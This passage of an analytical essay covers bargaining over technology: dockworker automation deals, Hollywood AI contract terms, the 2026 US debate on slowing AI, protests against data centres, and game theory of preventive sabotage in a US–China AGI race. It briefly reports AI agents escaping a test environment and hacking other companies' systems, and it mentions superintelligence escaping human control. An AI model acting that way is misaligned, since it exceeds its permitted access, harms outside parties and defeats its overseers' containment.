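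Fortunately for the employers, trade grew so fast in the 1960s, helped by military cargo for Vietnam, that they never had to pay the wage guarantee. In 1966 the union shared out the unused $13 million among its registered members. Casual workers and the lower-ranked "B" men had much less protection, although they too lost work to the new methods. The parties to a settlement can shift some of the harm onto people who took no part in negotiating it.

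The 1960 agreement had settled the dispute over one set of methods, but shipping containers then created a new dispute, because employers could have them packed by cheaper labour at inland warehouses. The ILWU struck for 134 days in 1971 and 1972, and gained a stronger pay guarantee and wider claims to container work.

The union and the PMA agreed on the next technology without a strike. According to the PMA's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025), the union accepted the right to automate whole terminals from 2008 in return for substantial benefits, including a pay guarantee and training. The PMA adds that paid union hours rose more than twice as much at automated terminals as at the others between 2015 and 2021. Automation may have created work, or cargo may only have moved to the terminals that had invested most. The Economic Roundtable, a research group working for the union, estimated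 that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021. Both figures could be correct, since work can grow at a terminal that would have needed even more workers without the machines.

### The Atlantic ports, 2024–25

The East Coast dockworkers refused to accept automation in return for money. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), broke off contract talks in June 2024 after it found that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automated gate to process lorries. About 45,000 members struck on 1 October, closing ports from Maine to Texas. They returned to work after three days with a promised pay rise of 62% over six years, but the two sides postponed negotiations over automation.

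The dockworkers' union and port employers on the US East and Gulf coasts reached a deal in January 2025, a week before their contract was due to expire. Donald Trump, then president-elect, had publicly sided with the union a month earlier, which made a long strike riskier for the employers. The new six-year contract kept an existing ban on fully automated terminals. Employers can install semi-automated cranes, but they reportedly have to add a job for each one. Nearly 99% of the union members who voted approved the contract.

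The disputes on both coasts ended in negotiated deals, but the deals divided the gains from technology differently. The Pacific union took money in return for letting the machines in, while the Atlantic union kept a veto over the most advanced ones. The veto meant that its members did not have to trust promises about what would happen later. However, ports forgo whatever full automation would have saved, and shippers and their customers bear part of that loss.

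### The AI terms of the Hollywood strikes

Film and television writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and actors for 118, partly over generative AI. The technology could not yet replace most of them, which may have made agreement easier. The studios were giving up control over a technology whose value they did not know, and the unions still had all their power to stop production.

The writers' contract lets studios use AI but keeps it from counting as a writer. A studio can't require writers to use AI, can't treat AI text as source material that would reduce a writer's pay or credit, and must disclose when it gives a writer AI-generated material. Actors won a right to consent and payment when a studio makes a digital replica of them. A studio that wants to use a fully synthetic performer in place of a human must notify the union and bargain. Writers and studios did not resolve whether studios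 may train AI on writers' past scripts.

The main weakness of these terms has been that they bind only the companies that signed them. Video game performers, who had a separate contract, struck for about eleven months in 2024 and 2025 to get similar protection. In 2025 a production company promoted an AI "actress" called Tilly Norwood, and the actors' union could only remind studios that they would have to bargain before using it. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 that autumn, users made clips of the actor Bryan Cranston without permission. No contract obliged OpenAI to respond, but it tightened its controls after Cranston and the union complained.

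A promise from the studios protects writers and actors only as long as the studios make most of what people watch, because audiences can also watch films made by companies with no union members. The dockworkers did not have this problem, because a ship has to use a port.

### The American dispute over slowing AI

The dispute over AI in 2026 reverses the usual roles. In the port and film disputes, workers resisted a technology that employers wanted. Now some of the people who build AI are asking the government to restrain it, and the government is refusing.

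In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies' systems. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the statement's explanation that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

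Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a dilemma like that of the Baruch Plan. Both sides may prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Unlike the two governments in 1946, the labs are subject to law, and a fine larger than the gain from racing would make slowing down the better choice for both.

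Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace on 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the idea. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, notes that no new law followed. On 30 November Amodei set out what a law should contain:

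- Companies would have to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with nearly the same access as employees.
- A lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Labs would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

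Amodei still opposes a pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him calling one "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and permanently ban superintelligence, which their bill defines as AI that exceeds human abilities in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) gives the threshold for the pause as 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training. According to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation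 to Create New Federal Agency*, violators could face 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Sanders argues that companies racing towards a cliff should brake, and that a few chief executives should not write their own rules.

President Trump rejects both approaches. He has called the claim that AI will destroy humanity a hoax and said the United States must not lose the race with China (NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity*). He has also asked why an industry would seek rules that could bankrupt it. At the United Nations in September, he said his government would encourage superintelligence and dismissed international controls as a "globalist scheme" (Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*). The United States and China were nevertheless discussing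 a channel for AI concerns at the time.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has made the most detailed case against the labs' proposals. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they set the frontier and need nobody's permission. He also calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports a third objection, that a department with the power to approve models would use it to censor their output.

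Sacks has a point that a duopoly may be able to cooperate without a law if the two companies can watch each other, because each can answer cheating by speeding up again. But a training run is much harder to see than a product launch. Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. The essay still accepts that the company delayed something, because it disclosed a delay to investors in its stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Amodei says only a law can make every company comply.

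Advocates of stricter rules distrust the labs for a different reason. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. The company had so far backed one federal bill, an industry draft that would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that regulators don't know how to tell which models will be dangerous, so approval could help companies justify carrying on.

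### What each side would have to trust

A slowdown would hurt AI companies and their investors, along with smaller developers if the rules covered them. Amodei's allies could answer Sacks's worry about small firms by exempting them, as Anthropic's June proposal did. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the proposal would cover only developers that use more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. But the company wants to review these limits every year. A small developer would have to trust that a future agency would not lower the limits, just as slaveholders would have had to trust future Congresses to keep paying.

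Court review could make that promise firmer. Before the midterm elections, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. A judge could then stop an agency from using its safety powers to punish political views. This would narrow the disagreement, though it would not satisfy someone who opposes any federal approval.

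Democrats are about to take control of Congress, having won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the bill's supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. A narrower bill is more likely to win their votes than a ban on superintelligence. Yet Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is strengthening a bipartisan AI safety bill and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Bernie Sanders plans to reintroduce the proposed ban in January (TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*).

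### Protest and violence over data centres

Most Americans who organise against AI are fighting data centres near their homes, which can raise electricity bills, use large amounts of water and make noise. Landes reports that voters considered about 45 local measures on data centres in November's elections and passed about 33 that restricted them. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* puts the number of local restrictions at more than 500. uncutnews.ch's *KI-Führungskräfte verstärken ihre Personensicherheit, da die Gegenreaktionen gewalttätig werden* (2026) repeats one count that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year. Some of those projects will have moved elsewhere.

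Residents have bargaining power here because a council can refuse permission. A developer can offer to pay for power lines or local services, and the council can make the offer a condition of the permit. The White House has instead relied on a voluntary pledge by companies to cover infrastructure costs, which gives residents less to enforce.

A few people have turned to violence. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Four days later a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The 20-year-old accused of this has pleaded not guilty. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), a Brazilian report on a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that neither attack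 killed anyone and that the researchers found no coordinated campaign. Vandals have also burned driverless taxis, according to Semafor's *Data-center proponents targeted by shooter* (2026).

Threats are far more common than attacks. According to the Chinese-language World Journal, CNN reviewed more than 100 police reports and found dozens of threats against data centres and officials, very few of which led to violence. In one case, workers fled an Amazon site in Virginia after a written threat that more than a dozen bombs were about to explode, but police found none. Officials have received threats whichever way they voted. The council in Marshall, Michigan, learned of a death threat nine days after passing the one-year moratorium that opponents wanted.

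The scale is tiny compared with the 3,000 or so Swing riots, even though the United States has more than 20 times as many people as England had then. One likely reason is that opponents can win by voting, which English labourers could not do. But few Americans have yet lost their living to AI, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if many did. In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, Abrams (2026) warns against treating local opposition as a security threat. She recommends that the authorities watch for signs of violent intent and answer the public's legitimate complaints.

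Job losses would be harder to settle than a dispute over a building. Acemoglu thinks AI will probably displace about 10% of jobs within a decade, according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*. Drawing on the Swing riots, Voth told the American Economic Association that the more jobs technology destroys, the more a country needs a welfare system that shares the gains. Anthropic says it is prepared to put significant money into its own plan for displaced workers, but nobody could force it to keep paying. Most office workers have no union like the dockworkers', and workers who have lost their jobs cannot strike. They would be safer with a tax or an ownership stake fixed in law while they can still bargain. That would keep providing them with income after they lost their bargaining power, as redistributed land did for farmers in South Korea and Taiwan.

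## Would a race for advanced AI provoke an attack?

People who fear AI in their own country can vote, strike or go to court, but a government that fears a rival country's AI must negotiate, attack the rival's programme or live with the result. Most writing on this choice concerns the United States, which leads in AI, and China, which is some months behind. The worry is that only one of them will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which would far exceed people at nearly all such tasks.

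### Why a rival might attack

A small lead in AI could grow quickly once AI systems can do most AI research, because the country with the best systems can use them to build better ones. Delaney describes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* how such a country might then disrupt its rivals' AI projects and build up economic, industrial and finally military superiority. It would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival and keep that position.

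This would be an extreme commitment problem. The leading country could promise beforehand to respect its rivals' sovereignty, and might mean it. But governments keep treaties partly because they would lose trade, allies and reputation by breaking them, and a country with a decisive advantage could ignore those penalties. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards. The United States might still choose to leave China alone, since a confrontation would use up resources and reduce trade, but the Chinese government's survival would then depend on Washington not changing its mind.

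Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals might also attack because they fear the leading country will lose control of its superintelligence and endanger everyone. A rival might do this even if it completely trusted the leading government's intentions, because a government that lost control couldn't keep its promises. In principle, this danger is easier to bargain over than conquest, since the leading country would be among the victims. But Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

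### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect these fears to produce what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The rivals' methods form a ladder:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn about the project.
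2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with the training data, the chips or the model itself, so that training produces a poor result.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down a data centre's cooling or power.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres or power plants.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, or the fighting spreads.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. The results of training are hard to predict even when nothing goes wrong, so a victim of sabotage may not realise that anyone interfered.

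They also think a state could not protect such a project. No defence can currently stop hypersonic missiles from hitting a data centre above ground. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still compromise it, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

If every government understood this, nobody would have to carry out an attack. The theory therefore predicts a stalemate, in which states hold back because they expect sabotage. Debs and Monteiro's model of secret arming gives the same result when rivals can see a weapons programme, but it also suggests that the stalemate could break down when they can't. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show what the computers are doing, so a rival might attack an ordinary commercial service or overlook a secret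 project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that threats of sabotage may become the default relationship between states, but only if sabotage is easy enough.

Nuclear deterrence also has a clearer trigger, because everyone can tell when a nuclear weapon has gone off. A country attacking an AI project would have to act on a forecast, before the dangerous event happened. Delaney points out that the leading country could add computers and enlarge its training runs little by little, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. Fearon's model of salami tactics works the same way. Vague limits can still deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if NATO never fired. Minor sabotage could also serve as a warning and leave time to negotiate before anyone used missiles.

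Delaney puts numbers on the argument, treating the United States as the leader and China as the possible attacker:

- There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China will attack in a way that sets American AI back by at least six months.
- If it does, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

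Multiplying the first two estimates gives a 42% chance of a serious attack, which includes cyberattacks and sabotage as well as missiles. Including the third gives about 25%, which leaves about 17% for the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. These estimates are one researcher's judgments, and they are less independent than the multiplication assumes because, as Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Russia may have a stronger motive than China, because it has little hope of competing in AI.

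### American planning to stop a Chinese breakthrough

The threatened country could also be the United States. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the former White House official Jacob Stokes for the Washington think tank CNAS, considers what the country should do if China came close to AGI first. It does not recommend a strike, but it does recommend that the government run a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

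The possible interventions include force. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes on sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, and then on the final option of missiles and bombs, which "would be the most dangerous". The headline presents this discussion as advice to bomb. TechRadar also writes that the report suggests AGI is inevitable, but CNAS says it makes no judgment about whether AGI will emerge.

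CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance. A state would have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and sometimes that could be unworkable. If this is right, the case for a strike is weak, because it would risk war with a nuclear power to prevent an advantage that might never appear.

The reaction in China shows that even discussing such plans can do harm. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that the think tank's ideas could later become official policy. Chinese leaders can't rule that out, so they have a reason to hide or protect their data centres. That would leave Washington less certain about what China is building and more inclined to fear the worst.

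### Why nuclear weapons might prevent an attack

James Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, doubts that AI will create one large enough to justify a war. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AGI would leave great powers vulnerable to nuclear retaliation, so being first to build it would bring no decisive military gain.

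Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could threaten the population behind it, so the outcome depended on the size of each side's forces and economy. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities even while it is losing on the battlefield. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it. Fearon compares the old kind of conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and the new kind to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the stakes can win the auction even if poorer and weaker.

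To escape this, a country with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, for several reasons:

- *Complexity.* The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation.
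- *Missing information.* Even a superintelligence can't predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in private. Decoys and random movements make the targets harder to find still.
- *Countermeasures.* The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks. It could also move submarines into large lakes such as Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters can't follow.
- *Other routes.* A perfect missile shield would not stop bombs that agents had smuggled into a country or placed in underwater drones near its ports.

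If China can still destroy American cities, the United States can't easily use superintelligence to take away what Beijing values most, so China has less to gain from stopping the United States from building it. Trying to stop it by force could also be ruinous for China, because the United States can retaliate.

The argument is weaker if AI advances suddenly, because a rival could be left exposed before it had moved its submarines or built its decoys. Fearon accepts that the arms race to restore a secure deterrent could itself be dangerous. Nuclear threats also protect vital interests much better than minor ones. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a complete monopoly of power from "subnuclear dominance", in which a country could, for example, cripple a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon while leaving its nuclear forces intact. Fearon agrees that AI could help a country to seize marginal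 territory, and that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. But a government has less reason to risk nuclear war over such a loss than over its own survival.

A larger gap is that Fearon takes no position on whether AI systems could themselves become a threat. A government that feared this would find little reassurance in its missiles, because a threat to American cities might not deter a superintelligence that had escaped human control.

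### Other reasons to wait

A country that is behind may be able to catch up without attacking. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND and another contributor to the collection, suggests that China could let the United States reach AGI first, copy the technology and try to put it to better use. China would then want to spy on American laboratories rather than bomb them. Delaney agrees that this could work if progress is fairly slow or if China can keep stealing models, but adds that China might have too few advanced chips to make full use of them.

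Chinese leaders may also not expect the danger. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that current methods can lead to superintelligence. A government with such doubts would have little reason to attack, but it might be caught unprepared if it was wrong.

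An attacker would then have to trade secrecy against damage. Mueller argues that attacks subtle enough to deny are likely to do limited damage. The American AI industry is large and spread over many companies and sites, so crippling it would take more than a few small strikes, and a large attack could bring military or even nuclear retaliation. Delaney replies that computing power is still concentrated enough to make sabotage fairly easy. How much damage sabotage can do therefore depends largely on how many sites a leading AI project needs. If one huge data centre is essential, a single act of sabotage could delay the project for months. If developers can train a model across dozens of sites, the attacker would have to accept a minor effect or launch an attack large enough that it could start a war.

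Threatening to respond in kind might not deter a country that is falling behind. If each side destroyed the other's best AI project, the trailing country would lose less. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for the other side's queen in chess.

These disagreements lead to opposite advice. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, to discourage conflict over AI and sustain its own progress. Hendrycks and colleagues want great powers to agree not to fortify their largest data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to limit missile defences. Resilience makes an attack less likely to work, but it also makes a breakthrough harder to stop. A rival that saw the protection going up might act before it was finished.

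### When an attack would pay

The two-period example of shifting power shows how the main disagreements are related. In it, the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and war reduces its payoff by 0.1, so attacking is worth 1.5 to it and waiting is worth at most 1.1.

That example treats the shift as certain, but nobody knows whether AI will bring one. Suppose it will with probability *s*. If it doesn't, the declining state keeps its 0.8 chance and can expect 0.7 in the second period. If it does, the state can expect only 0.1. Waiting is then worth up to

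1 + 0.7(1 − *s*) + 0.1*s* = 1.7 − 0.6*s*.

This is less than 1.5 whenever *s* is above one-third. A government could therefore attack even if it believed that its rival's AI would probably not change the balance of power.

Retaliation can reverse this result. If it raises the attacker's war losses from 0.1 to 0.7, attacking is worth 1.6 − 0.7 = 0.9. The rising state can offer the whole first prize, worth 1, so the declining state does better to accept, even if the shift is certain and will leave it with nothing later.

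The table adds two intermediate costs. It is based on the assumptions that war would cost the declining state the same in either period, and that the state gets nothing in the second period if fighting then would leave it worse off.

| Attacker's cost of war | Value of attacking | Attack pays if the chance of a shift is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 67% |
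| 0.7 | 0.9 | Never |

Fearon argues in effect that a decisive shift is unlikely and war would be very destructive, so an attack would be far from worthwhile. Hendrycks and colleagues think the shift is a serious possibility and that states can stop it by means much less destructive than war. Both could be right about the methods they have in mind. Nuclear weapons may deter an open attack on a great power's data centres without deterring covert sabotage, which could take the place of an attack much as Schram's "hassling" can replace a preventive war.

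The result also depends on how long the advantage would last. If the second period stands for many decades and its prize is worth 3 instead of 1, attacking is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.7 = 2.5. Waiting for a shift that is sure to happen is still worth at most 1. Losses from retaliation would then have to exceed 2.2 to make peace possible. A nuclear war might well cause losses that large, but a conventional response might not. The claim that superintelligence would bring *permanent* dominance therefore matters as much as the claim that it would bring dominance at all.

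The table also suggests that the country most likely to attack is one that already has superintelligence and wants to stop others from getting it. That country would probably face a weaker enemy, so it would lose less in a war. It would also know from experience what the technology can do. A country that is behind would have to attack a stronger rival based on a forecast of what the technology could do. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that a preventive attack is unlikely, but that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

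The evidence for this from nuclear history is mixed. A large gap in power seems to have made preventive conflict more likely, but the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly, partly because Soviet troops could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. If one country had a monopoly on superintelligence, a rival might have no comparable way to retaliate, unless it had nuclear weapons that could survive an attack.

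### False beliefs, ambiguity and speed

All these calculations depend on leaders' beliefs, which may be wrong. Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what decision-makers expect it to do. A government might attack if it thought its rival was about to build an AI that could disarm a nuclear power, even if no such AI is possible. Companies and individuals who want investment have strong reasons to describe AGI as world-changing, and governments have relatively little influence on these expectations. Mueller therefore advises the United States, while it leads the race, not to oversell AGI's military potential.

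In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar reply to Fearon, arguing that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each expect to win a war. For example, one of them might not know that a secret cyberattack had already damaged its defences.

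Fearon accepts part of this. A premeditated attempt to disarm a nuclear rival seems unlikely, because a leader would have to risk the country's cities on an untested plan. The danger would be greater in an intense crisis or the early stages of a war, when each side feared the other was about to strike. Such preemptive attacks have been rare, but exaggerated beliefs about AI could make them more tempting, as belief in the advantage of attacking did in 1914.

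Researchers disagree about whether slower progress would help. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, who worked with Fuhrmann on a study of attacks on nuclear programmes, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or how they would react. The longer this period lasts, the more chances there are to miscalculate. A faster race might therefore be safer, as long as each side could observe the other's progress. Kreps also hopes AGI could help leaders predict how rivals would interpret their actions.

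Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy in the same collection, considers speed itself a danger. Competition leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and it would likewise lead armies to automate decisions before they understood the systems. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to work out how to deter and reassure each other, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government might then feel it had to attack at once, with incomplete information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, although its purpose would be preventive. He also describes a "flash war", in which automated weapons on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. Nobody would have decided to start such a war, so fear of a rival's rise would not explain it.

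Ambiguity can either cause or prevent a war, depending on whether leaders put the chance of a shift above or below the one-third threshold. Suppose war costs the attacker 0.1 and leaders put the chance at 50%. They attack if they can learn nothing more. If they knew whether the shift was real, they would attack only when it was, so clearer information would halve the risk of war. But if leaders put the chance at 25%, they wait, and clearer information would lead them to attack in a quarter of cases. Kreps's argument is therefore strongest when fears of a rival's AI are already high.

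Powell's work on the speed of power shifts partly supports Brundage, since a breakthrough that took ten years would be easier to bargain over than one that took ten weeks. A very fast breakthrough could also make an attack impossible, because the rival would not notice in time. Delaney considers it most dangerous if AI transforms the balance of power over months or a few years, because a rival then has time to notice and respond, but the leader may still gain a decisive advantage.

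Kreps assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s. Estimates have since fallen, and Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AGI within a decade. A shorter wait would reduce the ambiguity that worries Kreps but add to the haste that worries Brundage.

### Attacks on data centres in wartime

Armed forces have already attacked data centres. Three days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in 2026, Iran launched drones at Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, damaging buildings and disrupting their power supply. The Intercept (2026) describes this as the first deliberate military attack on private data centres. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that Iran hit two centres in the Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain, and that American and Israeli forces bombed at least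 two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. In October Ukraine struck Yandex, the Russian internet company.

These attacks support the claim that data centres are hard to protect. They also weaken an objection Delaney considers, that leaders wouldn't contemplate bombing a rival's computing facilities because it is too far outside normal conduct. Ukraine's case shows that a nuclear arsenal doesn't protect a country's technology companies from every attack.

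But none of these attacks was meant to stop a rival's AI from shifting the balance of power. Georgia Tech reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the Amazon centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The centres may not have held American military data, which normally has to stay in the United States or on its military bases. An Iranian news agency later called the data centres and other property of big technology companies in the region "enemy technology infrastructure". Iran may therefore have wanted to hurt American companies and put pressure on the Gulf states that host them. Amazon's centres there served customers across the Middle East, and destroying them would not have stopped an American laboratory from building superintelligence.

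The attacks also took place during wars that had already begun. A state at war suffers most of the harm of war whether or not it strikes a data centre, so it may strike one for a small military or political gain. A country at peace would risk starting a war and suffering all the damage that followed. Most attacks on nuclear facilities also came in wartime.

Iran's strikes widened the war. Just Security, which publishes legal analysis, concludes that they began an armed conflict between Iran and the Emirates and Bahrain, which had not been fighting it. This makes the strikes slightly better evidence than an attack on an existing enemy would be, since Iran was willing to enter two new conflicts. But Iran was already under heavy bombardment by much stronger enemies, and the Emirates and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons, so its decision is weak evidence about whether China or the United States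 would bomb the other in peacetime.

Covert sabotage in peacetime has a stronger precedent in the long campaigns against nuclear programmes. If governments treat AI the same way, the most likely response to a rival's lead is a long confrontation in which projects fail and researchers are threatened, often without proof of who was responsible. It could still grow into a war if one side went too far or blamed the wrong country.

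### What would change the estimates

Fearon's argument depends on nuclear forces being able to survive an attack. It would be much weaker if AI allowed a navy to track all of a rival's submarines for months at a time, or to find mobile launchers despite decoys. Nobody can rehearse a complete first strike, but armed forces can test this tracking and detection in exercises. If submarines stayed hidden and new countermeasures kept pace with better AI, people who expect superintelligence to bring military dominance should become less confident that it will.

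A decisive shift would look more likely if AI systems took over most AI research and the leading country's advantage grew from months to years. Rivals would have less reason to attack if they kept catching up by copying or stealing models. Chinese decisions would be better evidence than American guesses about them. Internal orders to prepare attacks on AI projects, or large purchases of the means to carry them out, would support Delaney's estimate. Continued investment in copying American models and using them in industry would be evidence against it.

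The most direct evidence for mutual assured AI malfunction would be an act of peacetime sabotage that set a leading AI project back by six months, especially if the victim then slowed down instead of retaliating. The theory would look much weaker if a country openly raced towards superintelligence and its rivals knew but none interfered. The scenario exercise that CNAS recommends could also help by showing how officials weigh a feared breakthrough against the risk of war. But the players would know they faced no real retaliation, so a decision to strike in the exercise would be weaker evidence about a real crisis than a refusal to strike.

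## Can a deal over AI be made to hold?

An agreement to develop AI more slowly would remove much of the reason to attack a rival's data centres. So would a believable promise that the leading country won't use its lead to dominate everyone else. Either could collapse if a country could gain more by breaking it than its rivals could make it lose by retaliating.

### Why both countries might race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game in which two countries decide at the same time whether to develop AI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by paying less attention to risk. Whoever builds AGI first gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*, from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival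 accelerates has a lower chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, the expected harm from an accident, misuse or war.

Accelerating alone raises a country's expected benefit by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in the same prisoner's dilemma as the AI labs, and each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, so accelerating alone brings an extra 2. The table shows what a country can expect if the shared harm is smaller or larger than 2.

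| Own pace / rival's pace | Shared harm of 1 | Shared harm of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline / baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated / baseline | 7 | 5 |
| Accelerated / accelerated | 5 | 3 |
| Baseline / accelerated | 3 | 1 |

With a shared harm of 1, both countries accelerate and get 5 each, when they could have had 6. With a shared harm of 3, a country does best to stay at the baseline if its rival does too. Game theorists call this a coordination game. A slowdown can now last because neither side gains by cheating, but a race can last too, because neither side wants to be the only one to slow down.

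Fear of an accident therefore reduces the amount of trust required but doesn't remove the need for it. In the example, a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 67%. If the shared harm were 10, a 20% chance would be enough.

For a deal to hold, both governments have to fear the harm. If China put the harm at 3 and the United States put it at 1, the United States would accelerate whatever China did. China would expect this and accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the danger alike but acknowledge that real governments may not. President Trump, for example, publicly dismisses warnings of catastrophe as a hoax.

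The model also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer added 3 to the shared harm, a country whose rival was already accelerating would get a payoff of 1 by staying at the baseline and 0 by accelerating too, so it would hold back without a treaty. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that could change their result.

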